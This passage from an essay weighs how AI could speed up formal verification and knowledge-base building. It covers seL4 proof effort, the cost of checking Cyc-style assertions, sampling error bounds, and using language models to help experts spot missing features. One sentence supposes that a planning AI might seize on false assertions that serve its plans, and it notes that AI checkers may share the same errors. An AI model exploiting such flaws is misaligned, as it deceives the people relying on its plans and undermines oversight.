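For the same reason, AI changes some of the labour figures much more than others. If it cut seL4's 12 person-years by a factor of 100, the work would take about six person-weeks, and a proof checker would catch any false step. Past labour figures would then be a poor guide to what narrow verification can achieve. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people would still have to understand and audit.

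Suppose AI wrote 30 million assertions like Cyc's in a day. If a person spent one minute checking each, it would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, which is still an eighth of Cyc's total. Checking a random sample would take much less time, but, as in the drug trial, 3,000 checks that found no errors would still allow an error rate of almost one in 1,000, or up to 30,000 false assertions. A system that searches for plans might find the false assertions that are useful for its plans. Other AI systems could do the checking, though they may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the assertions.

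AI might help more with finding omissions, which checking assertions one by one will not reveal. Pathfinder's expert remembered missing features when he had to compare two diseases, and a language model could generate thousands of such comparisons for experts in every field. Researchers could test this cheaply by deleting some of Pathfinder's 108 features and counting how many the comparisons help experts recall.
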